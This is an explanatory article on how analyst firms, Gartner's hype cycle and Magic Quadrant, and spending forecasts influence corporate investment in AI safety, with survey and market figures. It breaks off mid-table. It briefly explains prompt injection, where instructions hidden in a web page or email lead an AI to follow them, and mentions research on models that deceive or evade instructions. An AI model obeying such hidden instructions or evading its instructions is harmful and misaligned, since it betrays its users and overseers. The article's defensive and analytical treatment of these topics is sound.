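# How hype cycles and analyst expectations shape corporate investment in AI safety

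## What are industry analysts, hype cycles and corporate AI safety work?

Industry analyst firms sell research and advice about technology markets. Gartner, Forrester and IDC are the best known. A bank that needs a new database may pay one of them to learn which products are mature and which suppliers are likely to survive. Suppliers also pay, to learn what banks want. Since 2025 these firms have also treated the risks of artificial intelligence as a market, with size forecasts, supplier rankings and a hype cycle, Gartner's curve of rising and falling expectations.

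Safety work is what companies do about those risks, and it covers evaluation (testing what an AI system can do, how it fails and what harm it could cause), assurance (giving outsiders grounds to trust a claim about the system) and engineering that makes harm less likely. All of it takes money and staff time, and most of it is invisible from outside. A company that reads an analyst's warning can therefore pay for safety work or just announce that it takes safety seriously, and for a while outsiders will have trouble telling the difference. It is an open question whether analysts' expectations push companies toward the spending or the announcement.

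### How analyst firms make their money

Gartner had revenue of $6.5 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Subscription research brought in $5.1 billion of that, conferences $645 million and consulting $552 million. The research business had about 13,300 client organisations. The average client's subscriptions were worth $388,000, according to Gartner's investor slides, *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results* (2026). Clients get a library of reports, a chatbot that answers from the library, and conversations with analysts, who will also review a vendor's proposal.

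Gartner counts more than 510,000 interactions with clients a year, and more than 23,000 briefings in which vendors describe their products to analysts. Each makes the other more valuable. For example, an analyst who has heard forty banks complain about a product knows something its maker would pay to learn, and knowing the maker's plans helps the analyst advise other banks.

Vendors pay analyst firms less than technology users do, but the sums are still large. Gartner's *2024 Annual Report* put vendors at "a little under one quarter" of contract value, the annual value of its active subscriptions. Contract value was $5.3 billion, so vendors were paying over $1 billion a year. Gartner's *Independence and Objectivity*, a page addressed to clients, says that the "vast majority" of the company's revenue comes from the end users of technology. Users account for about three quarters of subscriptions,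 which is a majority but arguably not a vast one, and the subscription figure excludes the exhibit space that vendors buy at Gartner's conferences. Forrester also said, in a letter written after it bought the research firm SiriusDecisions, that its sales force should sell mainly to user companies "like banks" and only secondarily to vendors.

Gartner rates vendors and also sells them strategic advice, which raises the worry that a vendor can buy a good review. Gartner (2025) says that it keeps its evaluative research separate from this advice and that influence over its coverage "is not, and has never been, for sale". Vendors don't have to be clients to be rated or to ask to brief an analyst. In advisory sessions, analysts may not discuss research in progress or coach a vendor on how to improve its rating. They also may not own shares in the sectors they cover.

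Influencer Relations, a consultancy that helps vendors inform and influence analysts, agrees that money alone won't put a vendor on a Gartner chart, but it thinks paying clients have advantages. They get enough access to work out what each analyst firm considers an ideal vendor and to present themselves that way, and analysts get to know the bigger clients better. The consultancy earns its living from vendors who believe this, which is a reason to discount its claims somewhat, but none of these advantages requires anyone to break Gartner's rules.

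Gartner also sells reprints, the right to hand out a published report. A vendor described favorably in a report can then use it as sales literature, while subscribing buyers use the same report as research.

Securities analysts do a different job: they forecast the earnings of listed companies for investors. *Analyzing Analyst Recommendations* (last reviewed in 2010), from the US stock-market regulator, the SEC, sorts them by employer. Sell-side analysts work for brokerages, which may also sell investment-banking services to the companies the analysts study. Buy-side analysts work for funds that invest, and independent analysts sell their research by subscription. The sell-side conflict of interest resembles Gartner's, but outside rules govern it, whereas the restrictions on Gartner's analysts described above are Gartner's own policies. Rule changes that the SEC approved in 2002 bar brokerages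 from tying an analyst's pay to particular banking deals and require them to disclose their interests.

Securities analysts cover Gartner itself. S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Gartner, Inc. FQ4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026) lists twelve of them as participants, from firms including Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and UBS. Their consensus forecast for the quarter was $3.51 of earnings a share. Actual earnings were $3.94, about 12% higher, so anyone could calculate the forecast's error that morning. An industry analyst's prediction that a technology will matter in five years can seldom be checked so quickly or precisely.

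### The hype cycle

Jackie Fenn drew the hype cycle in 1995, during her first year at Gartner. She had noticed that excitement about a new technology tended to run far ahead of what the technology could do, then to collapse, and that the useful products often came after the collapse. Gartner (2003) presented the curve as "the typical progression of an emerging technology". The vertical axis shows expectations and the horizontal axis shows time. The allegorical names of the stages owe something to John Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress*, and Gartner describes them roughly as follows:

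1. Innovation Trigger. A possible breakthrough and some early demonstrations attract the press. Often there is no usable product yet.
2. Peak of Inflated Expectations. Publicity produces a number of success stories, along with scores of failures. Some companies act and many don't.
3. Trough of Disillusionment. Experiments fail to deliver, interest wanes and some producers go under. Investment continues only if the survivors improve their products enough to satisfy early adopters.
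4. Slope of Enlightenment. More companies understand what the technology is good for, later versions appear and more enterprises pay for pilots.
5. Plateau of Productivity. Mainstream adoption takes off and the benefits are plain.

The line is really two curves joined together. The hump on the left is a bell curve of enthusiasm. The rise on the right is an S-curve of the kind that describes performance, slow at first, then quick, then level. The vertical axis therefore changes its meaning somewhere in the trough, from what people hope for to something closer to what the technology does. (Whether real technologies follow the curve at all is disputed.)

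A published hype cycle covers one field and shows a few dozen technologies as dots along a curve. Gartner updates the charts every year. Analysts place the dots by judgement rather than by formula, drawing on talks with clients, vendor briefings, forecasts and press coverage. They then defend each placement to colleagues who disagree.

Clients use the result to time their purchases. Gartner's advice depends on how much risk the client will accept. A bold company might move early and accept some losses, a moderate one should insist on a cost-benefit analysis first, and a cautious one may do better to wait until others have shown results. Fenn has warned against waiting too long, since a company can suffer more from missing a technology than from buying it early.

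This makes sense for a database but fits safety less well. A technology reaches the plateau when its benefits are visible, but nobody sees the accidents that a safety measure prevents. A company that treated safety tools as one more technology on the curve would have reason to hold back investment in the trough, even if the hazard were just as large as at the peak.

### The Magic Quadrant

The hype cycle helps a client decide when to buy. Another Gartner chart, the Magic Quadrant, helps the client choose a vendor. It plots the vendors in a single market as dots on two axes, "ability to execute" (vertical) and "completeness of vision" (horizontal). Gartner's *FAQ* lists fifteen weighted criteria behind the two scores. Seven are for execution, including the product itself and the vendor's financial viability, pricing and customer experience. The other eight are for vision, including the vendor's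 understanding of the market, product strategy and record of innovation.

Two lines divide the chart into four boxes. Leaders, at the top right, have mature products and enough influence to affect the market's direction. Challengers, at the top left, execute well but may lack a plan to keep attracting new customers. Large vendors in old markets are often Challengers. Visionaries, at the bottom right, share Gartner's view of where the market is heading but have yet to prove they can deliver. Niche Players, at the bottom left, may serve one segment or region well, be new, or be struggling.

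Gartner publishes a Magic Quadrant chart only for markets it considers "established, distinct and viable", and may cover an emerging one with a plainer document called a Market Guide. The first Magic Quadrant for a market therefore signals that Gartner now considers it established. Gartner tells clients to treat the chart as a starting point and to consult other research before they choose a vendor.

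Four of the fifteen criteria concern sales or marketing, and none is specifically about whether a product prevents harm. An analyst can consider that when assessing the product, and a good analyst presumably would. But a vendor of AI safety tools could in principle place well because of its finances, sales force and roadmap, even with little evidence that its tools work.

### Who does safety work, and what it consists of

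AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train models. Enterprises, such as banks, insurers and hospitals, buy access to models and deploy them. A few firms do both, including Google, which also uses models in its own offices. A developer can change the model itself, while an enterprise can usually control only where it uses the model, which data and permissions the model gets, and who checks the output. The table gives an illustrative example of each kind of work.

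| | AI developer | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Before a release, biologists measure whether novices with access to the model plan a dangerous experiment better than novices with only a search engine. | A bank runs several thousand past loan applications through a model it means to buy and compares the error rates for different groups of applicants. |
| Assurance | An outside evaluator reads the developer's internal test results and publishes its own judgement of the developer's risk claims. | An auditor checks how the company manages its AI systems against the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and issues a certificate. |
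| Safety engineering | Engineers train a filter that catches requests for help with weapons and place it in front of the model. | Engineers change a customer-service agent so that it cannot pay a refund above a set sum until an employee approves. |

Developers also study why models deceive or evade instructions, watch for misuse after release and guard the model's files against theft. Enterprises also list the AI systems their staff use, question suppliers, train employees and plan for incidents. Some of this work overlaps with other fields. Guarding a model against hackers is also cybersecurity, and keeping customer records out of a chatbot is also privacy compliance. Renaming a team can therefore change whether a company counts its salaries as AI safety spending.

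Analyst firms mainly advise enterprises. In its investor slides, Gartner cites helping a chief information officer set up an AI governance framework for "responsible and effective use" as an example of its work. One product for this purpose is an AI governance platform, software that lists a company's AI systems, applies the company's policies to them and collects evidence of compliance. Gartner also advises technology providers, but on which products to back and how to bring them to market and price them. If analysts affect safety work inside AI developers, they most likely do so indirectly, when enterprise customers ask developers for what analysts have recommended.

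### From the name of a market to a line in a budget

An analyst's opinion leads to spending on safety only after several steps. The analyst names a market, vendors enter it, and buyers draw up a shortlist from the vendors the analyst has listed. Someone at the buying company then decides whether to approve a budget line.

The way analysts name markets can be arbitrary. Pollock (2016), a professor at the University of Edinburgh Business School, describes how Gartner's analysts found their Magic Quadrant for "social software" too cluttered to read. In their experience, a useful chart holds between 10 and 25 vendors, so they split the market into software used inside the workplace, software facing the public, and customer management through social media, and gave each its own chart. Pollock calls such markets "prosthetic" because they make up for a limitation of the chart and reflect no real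 division between products. He adds that Forrester does the same to suit its own ranking, which holds seven to ten vendors. Pollock draws on ten years of fieldwork, but he concedes that he doesn't know how many of Gartner's 350 or so charts began this way. He also makes the larger claim that these markets go on to shape what firms invent, which the article argues for but does not measure.

When analysts name a new market for AI safety products, more safety work doesn't necessarily follow. A vendor may build a new product, or it may put the new name on one it already sells. A buyer may go through a shortlist and purchase nothing. If the buyer does purchase, the money may come out of the existing security budget, in which case total spending on safety stays the same.

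The order of events can also mislead, because the same event may have caused both an analyst report and the spending that followed it. Gartner's annual report for 2025 describes a neural network that goes through clients' searches and questions to find their most urgent needs, after which "Analysts then write to those priorities." Suppose a new law frightens a thousand companies into asking about AI risk. Gartner publishes on the subject, and six months later the companies set money aside, perhaps because of the law rather than the report.

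If companies were really funding safety work, we would expect them to have staff who work mainly on safety and to spend money on it every year. They would finish tests before launching a product, and sometimes delay the launch or change the product because of the results. They would give outside auditors access that they could easily have refused. Some of the spending would also continue through the trough of the hype cycle, when the subject was no longer fashionable. If analysts were part of the reason, spending would rise more in companies that follow analysts closely than in similar companies under the same laws that don't.

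If a company's safety work were advertising, it would publish more safety pages, badges and reprinted charts while its headcount and test results stayed the same. It would also give old products new category names, and its activity would rise and fall with press attention. Researchers call it decoupling when an organisation formally adopts a policy but carries on as before, and safety-washing when a company presents itself or its product as safer than its actual work justifies.

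Many companies will fall somewhere in between. A bank might buy a governance platform, register every model it owns and earn a certificate, but never get round to limiting what its customer-service agent is allowed to do. It would have spent real money on safety without reducing the risk the agent poses to customers.

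## How much do companies spend on AI safety?

Nobody has a reliable total. Published estimates range from about 0.01% to 8.6% of AI spending, mainly because they count different things. The lowest covers one type of software that companies buy. The highest comes from executives' estimates of everything their companies spend on "AI ethics", including salaries.

### Gartner's forecast for "securing AI"

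In August 2026, Gartner (2026) forecast that spending on "securing AI" would reach $2.835 billion that year, 83% more than in 2025. It expects almost $4.8 billion in 2027 and almost $7.7 billion in 2028. Gartner's announcement lists the market's segments without defining them, so the descriptions below are only a rough guide to what such products usually do.

| Segment | What the products usually do | 2026 ($m) | 2027 ($m) |
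|---|---|---|---|
| AI application security | Protect software built on AI models from attack | 508 | 851 |
| AI usage control | Monitor and limit which AI services employees use and what data they send | 433 | 749 |
| AI governance platforms | List AI systems, apply policies and collect evidence of compliance | 275 | 462 |
| AI gateways | Pass requests to models through one checkpoint that can log or block them | 251 | 429 |
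| Other | (no explanation) | 1,368 | 2,292 |
| Total | | 2,835 | 4,783 |

Gartner's "other" category is almost as large as its four main market areas combined. It might consist of consulting or of security features inside bigger products, but the announcement doesn't include enough detail to tell.

The forecast also covers only what companies buy, so it leaves out safety work done by their own staff. If a bank pays ten of its engineers to test a chatbot for a year, their salaries would not appear in this table.

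### The choice of denominator

In May 2026, Gartner (2026) forecast that spending on AI of every kind would total $2.59 trillion that year. For every $1,000 spent on AI, about $1.09 goes to securing it and about 11 cents to governance platforms.

Most of the $2.59 trillion has little to do with the companies that would buy a governance platform, so the small share spent on governance platforms is not necessarily a sign of neglect. Infrastructure, which includes servers, chips, networks and devices, accounts for $1.43 trillion. Gartner says technology companies and the largest cloud providers have driven most AI spending so far. In an earlier forecast that itemised devices, Gartner (2025) expected smartphones and PCs with AI features to make up $538 billion of the $2.02 trillion in AI spending for 2026. Someone who buys one of these phones adds to total AI spending without creating any need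 for a governance platform.

Safety spending can also be compared with a much smaller total. In July, Gartner (2026) forecast that end users would spend $64 billion in 2026 on AI models and the platforms for building with them. Spending on securing AI is about 4.4% of that amount, and spending on governance platforms is about 0.4%. These percentages are forty times higher than with the larger total, although the amount spent on safety is the same.

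| Compared with | Size in 2026 | Securing AI ($2,835m) | Governance platforms ($275m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI spending (May forecast) | $2,596 billion | 0.11% | 0.01% |
| All AI spending except infrastructure (May forecast) | $1,164 billion | 0.24% | 0.02% |
| AI models and platforms (July forecast) | $64 billion | 4.4% | 0.4% |

The $64 billion is closer to the spending an ordinary company decides on when it adopts AI, but it is probably too small. It leaves out the $453 billion that Gartner expects companies to spend on AI software and the $586 billion on AI services, even though a hospital that buys a records system with a built-in AI assistant has to govern that assistant too. The 4.4% compares two separate markets and isn't strictly a share, because the $64 billion doesn't include spending on securing AI.

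Both figures are calculated correctly, so a vendor that wants to show that companies neglect AI risk can quote 0.11%, and a company that wants to look responsible can quote about 4.4%. The middle row is arguably the fairest for enterprises, but it still includes a lot of consulting and ordinary software.

The larger denominator, total AI spending, also keeps changing. In September 2025 Gartner forecast $2.02 trillion for 2026, and in January Gartner (2026) raised that to $2.53 trillion. In November 2026 it forecast $4 trillion for 2027, a 47.5% increase, which implies a little over $2.7 trillion for 2026. The 2026 estimate therefore rose by roughly $700 billion in fourteen months, about 250 times the market for securing AI. Some of the rise probably reflects a change of scope rather than of outlook, because between September and January Gartner also raised its figure for 2025, a year that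 was almost over, from $1.48 trillion to $1.76 trillion.

The trend is slightly more reliable than the level. Gartner's growth rates imply that spending on securing AI rose from about 0.09% of all AI spending in 2025 to 0.11% in 2026, and from 3.9% to 4.4% of the market for models and platforms. If Gartner measured both years the same way, spending on AI security products is growing faster than AI spending overall, from a very low base.

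### Two forecasts for AI governance

Six months before the August table, Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) put 2026 spending on AI governance at $492 million, 79% more than the table's $275 million for the same year.

The growth rates look just as far apart. In February, Gartner expected spending to "surpass" $1 billion by 2030. Getting there from $492 million in four years takes growth of at least about 19% a year ((1,000/492)^(1/4) − 1). In August, Gartner forecast growth of 68% for 2027 alone.

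The two forecasts can't both be right about 2026 if they measure the same thing. This is a bigger problem than their difference in growth, because both could still be right about 2030. If spending reaches the $462 million forecast in August for 2027, it would need to grow by only about 29% a year after that to reach $1 billion in 2030.

The two forecasts may not cover the same spending. The February article is about governance platforms, but it gives the $492 million as a figure for "AI governance" and at one point calls the $1 billion "total compliance spend". If that forecast included consultants' fees, or the AI modules that vendors add to older compliance software, it would be larger than one for specialised platforms. Gartner's August announcement does mention that established vendors are adding AI features to existing governance systems, but neither announcement lists what the sum includes.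 Different analysts spoke for the two forecasts, so the gap could also come from different methods, or Gartner may have lowered its estimate.

Different definitions could therefore explain the gap, but there's no evidence that they do. The two forecasts are best kept separate, because applying August's growth rate to February's level would give $827 million for 2027, a figure that appears in neither forecast.

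### Security spending and safety spending

Market names make it easy to confuse protecting AI, using AI to protect other things, and preventing AI from doing harm.

By "securing AI," Gartner mostly means protecting AI systems from attackers. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email so that an AI system reading it will follow them. Gartner predicts that by 2029 more than half of successful attacks on AI agents (systems that take actions by themselves) will exploit prompt injection or weak access controls.

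A bank might also use AI to spot suspicious logins, which protects the bank but doesn't make the AI safer. Gartner's May forecast puts "AI cybersecurity" spending at $51 billion in 2026. The announcement doesn't define the category, but it is eighteen times the size of the market for securing AI, so it is probably mostly security products that use AI. Counting it all as safety spending would put safety's share of all AI spending at 2%, which is probably too high.

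An AI system can also do harm without an attacker. A loan model might turn down good applicants from one neighbourhood, or a customer-service agent might issue refunds by mistake. None of these forecasts separates out what companies spend to prevent this kind of harm. Spending on governance platforms comes closest, since these platforms track which systems a company has tested, but buying one doesn't in itself make any system safer.

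In practice the categories overlap. A limit on refunds stops both an agent that an attacker has hijacked and one that has made an error. Some of the $2,835 million therefore prevents harm by AI, though nobody can say how much.

### What companies report in surveys

Surveys can include staff and training, which market forecasts leave out. The best-known figure comes from *The AI ethics trust engine*, published by the IBM Institute for Business Value in October 2025. IBM and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 915 executives in 18 industries, who reported that AI ethics took 7.0% of their AI spending in 2024 and expected it to take 8.6% in 2025. IBM's AI Ethics Board sponsored the work, and a joint lab of IBM and the University of Notre Dame paid for part of it.

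IBM's figure is much higher than Gartner's partly because it includes far more. IBM's respondents counted training, tools, personnel, outside consulting and research. IBM defines AI ethics to include privacy, fairness, robustness and technology misuse, as well as environmental sustainability, inclusion and "moral agency". A course on data protection could count, and perhaps a study of how much electricity a model uses.

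A company with an AI budget of $10 million would spend $860,000 on AI ethics at IBM's 8.6%, and about $11,000 on products to secure AI at Gartner's 0.11%. Both could be true of the same company if nearly all the ethics money went on salaries, courses and consultants. But IBM's percentage can't be applied to Gartner's total, which includes cloud companies' data centres. IBM's respondents put AI at 10–12% of their IT budgets, so they were thinking only of what an enterprise spends on AI. Applying their percentage to Gartner's total would give $223 billion a year, almost eighty times the market for securing AI.

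There are also reasons to doubt the 8.6% figure even as an estimate of spending on AI ethics. Few companies track this spending separately, so most executives were presumably estimating. IBM doesn't print the survey question behind its spending chart, though it does for its benefits chart, and respondents who had just read a broad definition of ethics might well have counted generously. Only 35% of respondents reported even partial adoption of a dedicated AI ethics team, and 60% named lack of money as a key obstacle. We'd expect those answers if the 8.6% were too high, but they are also compatible with high spending if lawyers and engineers do the work alongside their other duties.

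IBM adds that companies spent more than they had predicted, 7.0% in 2024 against a projected 4.3%. The projection came from an earlier survey, though, so different executives may have answered a different question. IBM also reports that companies that devoted the largest share of their AI spending to ethics credited AI with 30% more operating profit than those that devoted the smallest share. This is a correlation, and IBM says that ethics spending explains only a modest part of the benefit. IBM also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells AI software and consulting.

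For the more recent *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), McKinsey surveyed about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026 on "responsible AI", its name for the practices that make AI trustworthy. Organisations that invested $25 million or more scored higher on McKinsey's maturity scale and were far more likely to say that AI had raised their operating profit by more than 5%. The threshold is in dollars rather than a percentage, so it mostly picks out large companies. Profitable companies may also have more to spend. All the respondents were responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk or investment, so companies with nobody in such a role were unlikely to be in the sample. McKinsey also sells advice on responsible AI.

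The main source on staffing is the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), which the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, produced with Credo AI, a vendor of AI governance software. It draws on a survey of more than 670 people in spring 2024. The survey found that 77% of respondents' organisations were working on AI governance, but the question was roughly "Are you actively working on AI governance?", so a company with one lawyer drafting a policy part-time could truthfully answer yes. Asked about obstacles, 37% of respondents said they had too few resources for the work required, 32% cited budget constraints and 31% cited a shortage of qualified staff.

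The IAPP surveyed its members again between April and June 2025. Its *Organizational Digital Governance Report* (2025) draws on more than 600 responses. In it, the IAPP promised separate publications on matters such as team size and budget.

Much of the work seems to go to people who already have another job. In the 2024 survey, 59% of privacy teams had taken on extra responsibility for AI governance. ISACA (2026), an association for people who work in technology audit, security and risk, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals, and 43% said their privacy budget was underfunded. A company that gives AI governance to its privacy team without adding staff can report that it has a governance function while its total spending stays the same.

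The AI Index, Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, also has figures on staff. According to a summary by the blogger xuanjin001 (2026), in *AI Index Report 2026*, the number of roles specific to AI governance grew by 17% in 2025. That could mean a few hundred new jobs or thousands, depending on the starting number. The share of businesses with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11%. The summary also lists gaps in knowledge as an obstacle for 59% of organisations, close to the "nearly 60 percent" that McKinsey reports. Both figures may well come from the same survey, so it would be a mistake to treat them as independent confirmation.

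### The British market for AI assurance

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* estimates that the country's AI assurance market, with 524 firms, was worth £1.01 billion in gross value added in 2024. Gross value added is what firms produce minus what they pay for bought-in goods and services, so their sales must be higher. The research behind the estimate, which the government published separately, counts 12,572 employees.

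The £1.01 billion figure for AI assurance in Britain was about $1.3 billion at 2024 exchange rates, nearly five times what Gartner expects the whole world to spend on AI governance platforms in 2026. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because assurance consists largely of people's time, such as auditors' and consultants' hours, which a forecast of software sales leaves out.

The British figure is a generous estimate. Only 84 of the 524 firms specialise in AI assurance, and those 84 account for about £360 million, according to *What is AI assurance* by BCS, Britain's professional body for computing. The rest of the total comes from firms that also do other things, so somebody had to decide how much of their business was assurance. The estimate also measures what British firms supply, and some of their customers may be abroad, so it doesn't show what British companies spend.

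The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* puts the AI sector's value added at £11.8 billion. Assurance equals 8.6% of that, or about 3% counting only the specialists. (The match with IBM's 8.6% is a coincidence.) The UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* reports that cyber security employs 69,600 people, more than five times as many as AI assurance did in 2024.

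Official projections of the market's size in 2035 differ almost threefold. The roadmap says it could pass £18.8 billion if barriers to widespread AI adoption come down, which would require growth of about 30% a year. The earlier research projects £6.53 billion, or growth of about 18% a year. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market* bases the lower figure on the assumption that growth would continue at about the rate of the previous five years, even if many of the present obstacles remained. The government's summary gives the same figure but makes it depend on a more optimistic condition, that "opportunities to drive future growth are realised".

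Frontier Economics also argues that the market is smaller than it should be, and two of its reasons apply well beyond Britain. First, buyers struggle to judge the quality of assurance before they pay for it. Second, some of the benefit goes to others, such as a loan applicant whom a bank would otherwise have wrongly refused, so a company that weighs only its own gains will tend to buy too little.

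### What AI developers disclose

These figures provide little information about the companies that build the models. An outsider would want to know how many of a developer's employees work mainly on safety and how much computing power and funding they get.

Computing power is an especially useful measure, since researchers can do little with a large model without it and every other team wants it too. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then, spread over four years, to a new team that would work on controlling AI systems smarter than people. The pledge was unusually specific, but OpenAI didn't say how much computing power the 20% represented, so outsiders couldn't check whether the team was getting it. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

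Developers publish safety test results, but not in a form that allows much comparison. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, looked at seven prominent models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which have since had successors. Almost all the developers reported scores on shared tests of mathematics, science and coding, but most results for shared tests of safety and responsibility were missing. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the safety and responsibility tests.

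Stanford HAI notes that blank entries don't show neglect. Developers test their models internally and hire people to attack them, but rarely report this work against a common set of tests. Even full results wouldn't show the resources behind them, because each test or study might appear in a report as a single number. One engineer can run a public test overnight, while a careful study of whether a model helps novices build weapons may take months and need specialists.

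### Why company accounts don't show it

Company accounts sort costs by type, such as salaries and rent, or by broad function, such as research and marketing, so safety spending doesn't appear as a separate item. Suppose a bank spends three weeks checking a loan model for bias. The data scientist's time goes under model development, the lawyer's under legal costs, the outside statistician's bill under professional fees, and the computing bill under the IT department. Every cost is in the books, but nobody could add them up without asking the people involved how they had spent their time.

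It is also not always clear what counts as safety spending. An engineer who makes a medical chatbot give fewer wrong answers has made it both safer and a better product. Counting all of that engineer's salary as safety spending would mean including much ordinary quality control, while counting none of it would leave out some of the work that matters most to patients.

A company's most expensive safety decisions may not be recorded as safety spending. A developer that delays a model's release by two months because of a test result loses two months of sales, which don't appear in its accounts. A bank that decides not to let an AI agent approve refunds keeps paying staff to do it, and records their pay as ordinary wages.

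The way companies organise AI governance also makes spending hard to measure. In the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, Credo AI's founder, Navrina Singh, observes that companies often split this work between privacy, legal, security and risk teams. Half of AI governance professionals work in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal departments, where they share a budget with other work. In addition, 61% of respondents said that a lack of tangible metrics made it hard to report on AI governance inside their own organisations.

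## How can a forecast change what it forecasts?

A forecast of what companies will spend, unlike a weather forecast, can change the outcome, because the companies can read it. A finance director who learns that other firms expect to double their safety budgets may raise the budget to keep up, ignore the news, or decide that others are handling the problem and spend less. Sociologists use the word performativity for the power of a description or forecast to change what it describes. Even perfect accounts of safety spending therefore wouldn't show how much of it resulted from what analysts told companies.

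### Moore's law as a prophecy

Researchers in the sociology of expectations study how hopes and predictions about a technology affect its development. Their best-known case is Moore's law. In the 1960s Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the complexity of microchips would keep multiplying by the same factor in each period, and for decades it did. Harro van Lente, a Dutch scholar of technology, argued in a 1993 thesis that the prediction was self-fulfilling.

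Chips improved as Moore had predicted, van Lente wrote, because "actors have taken up the prophecy, and acted accordingly". If a chip maker expects its rivals to double the power of their chips in two years, it pays for the research it needs to keep pace, because otherwise its next product will be out of date on the day it goes on sale. The firms that supply its machines and write software for its chips reason the same way. Once enough firms plan around the prediction, it makes sense for the others to do so too, whatever they think of Moore's original reasoning.

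A promise can also become an obligation. Van Lente described a cycle in which sponsors back a general promise, turn it into specific requirements and then judge progress against them. Chip makers that missed the expected pace eventually counted as behind schedule, although no one had formally agreed to a schedule.

Pollock and Williams (2010), in *The business of expectations*, accept this history but caution that shared belief alone isn't enough to make a forecast come true. If it were, any rumour would come true once enough trusted people had repeated it. Belief in Moore's law brought in research money, but the research still had to work, and newcomers with other ideas could have disrupted the plan. Some forecasts have more effect than others, and the idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy doesn't explain why.

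### Four types of performativity

Donald MacKenzie, another Edinburgh sociologist, studied a formula for pricing options, which are contracts that give their owner the right to buy or sell a share later at a set price. In *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), he distinguished four things that can happen when people use an economic theory. The definitions below follow Pollock and Williams, and the examples are invented.

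- **Generic performativity.** People use the theory, with little or no observable effect. Traders look up the formula's price and then trade as they always have.
- **Effective performativity.** Using the theory makes a difference. Traders with the formula to hand feel more confident and trade more options.
- **Barnesian performativity**, named after the sociologist Barry Barnes. Using the theory brings about the state of affairs it describes. Traders buy options that are cheap by the formula and sell those that are dear, until market prices match it.
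- **Counterperformativity.** Using the theory makes it a worse description. Traders trust the formula so much that they take on large risks and cause a crash of a kind it treats as nearly impossible.

The types overlap. Barnesian performativity and counterperformativity both make a difference, though in opposite directions, so both also count as effective performativity. A self-fulfilling prophecy such as Moore's law is Barnesian.

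Any theory holds only in certain circumstances. The French sociologist Michel Callon argues that a theory's supporters succeed when they build those circumstances, which he calls its "world", out of people, equipment and rules, until others have no choice but to deal with them. The option formula depends on traders who can calculate with it and an exchange where they can trade cheaply. By the same reasoning, a forecast of spending on AI governance depends on managers whose job is to buy governance software, products for them to buy and auditors who ask to see the result.

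This list of things to look for is useful, but it is easy to apply with too much hindsight. Someone can always explain a successful forecast by pointing to the world its supporters built, or a failed one by saying they didn't build enough. To test the idea, a researcher would have to describe the world a forecast needs before the outcome is known.

### Three cases from Gartner

Pollock and Williams looked for differences in influence by watching Gartner at work. They hadn't set out to study the company, but it kept coming up while one of them spent almost a year observing a local council in England buy software. A few years later, while researching the design of large software packages, they saw how Gartner's analysts put together a Magic Quadrant, and they began going to conferences where they knew the analysts would be. They say "luck" shaped the study as much as theory did. Cases found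 this way can show how influence works but not how common it is.

The council, referred to as Melchester, wanted customer relationship management software to keep track of its dealings with the public. Its favourite supplier, "NewVendor", had pitched well, but the buyers were nervous because nobody at the council had heard of the company before. The IT manager rang Gartner for a rating. The analyst in Britain didn't know NewVendor, and neither did two colleagues in the United States who dealt with hundreds of client calls a year. Gartner then wrote that it did not believe the proposal was "necessarily in the best interests" of the council.

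NewVendor replied that in its two years it had not sought analysts' attention, because they had no category for what it sold. Gartner answered that established suppliers already offered the same thing. The council asked for a proper assessment, and an American analyst met NewVendor a couple of weeks later. She was "impressed", and told the council not to read too much into Gartner's unfamiliarity with the company. But some of the buyers had become highly sceptical and were gathering support against NewVendor, and the council soon dropped the company.

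Pollock and Williams call the definitions and categories of a market "infrastructural knowledge". They consider its influence strong and enduring because people stop noticing a category once they are used to it. The case supports this only in part. In *Why IT Vendors Should Take Industry Analysts (More) Seriously*, a short summary for vendors, Pollock writes that a critical review of a newcomer's product "led to its rejection". But in the longer account, Gartner's last opinion was favourable, and the buyers had been uneasy before anyone called Gartner. Gartner's letter probably gave the sceptics a respectable argument, but nobody can know whether the council would have signed without it. The idea that a missing category was to blame also came from NewVendor, which had an obvious reason to prefer that explanation to its own obscurity.

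The next case is funnier. At a yearly conference on technology in higher education, a Gartner analyst showed an audience of over 200 people his old slides and asked them to vote on his predictions. In 1996 he had said that distance learning would be a mainstream activity on 80% of campuses by 2001. About ten years later, few hands went up for the claim that this had happened. He then asked how many campuses had courses taught partly online, got a few more hands, and moved on. He had also expected Western Governors University, a new online institution, to have a dramatic impact. The audience laughed at the name. He replied that it had at least frightened university presidents into thinking about technology. (It has since become one of the largest universities in the United States, so the laughter was premature too.)

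Pollock and Williams call such predictions "visions let loose". Analysts launch them to provoke interest, don't build on them or defend them much, and seem to suffer no loss of reputation when they turn out wrong. Pollock and Williams consider the predictions' influence temporary. That is plausible, but they observed the analyst looking back on his predictions. They didn't see how the audience responded when he first made them, so they couldn't observe how many campuses changed their plans in 1996.

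The last case is the Magic Quadrant, which they class under "statements and their world", borrowing from Callon. An analyst told another audience that comparing what software could do was no longer enough. He said that buyers kept systems for longer and so were choosing a partner, and that vision and ability to execute should make up about half of their criteria. Those are the two axes of Gartner's chart, so he was teaching buyers to want the information that Gartner sells.

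The chart's contents came partly from conversation. Pollock and Williams watched an analyst tell an IT manager that a customer of "SoftCo" was £2 million over budget before it had started to install the software. The manager defended SoftCo and blamed the customer's inexperience, and the two argued about it. SoftCo complained in an email that it had proved the analyst "wrong in every single sentence" of his comments on its last rating, and that this had only made him more hostile. But Gartner stressed procedure. One analyst said a report took 42 days to pass review and that as many as 17 people might criticise a controversial one.

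| What analysts produce | Name in the typology | Influence | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions and categories of markets | Infrastructural knowledge | Strong and enduring | Analysts proceed slowly and tend to stick to a classification |
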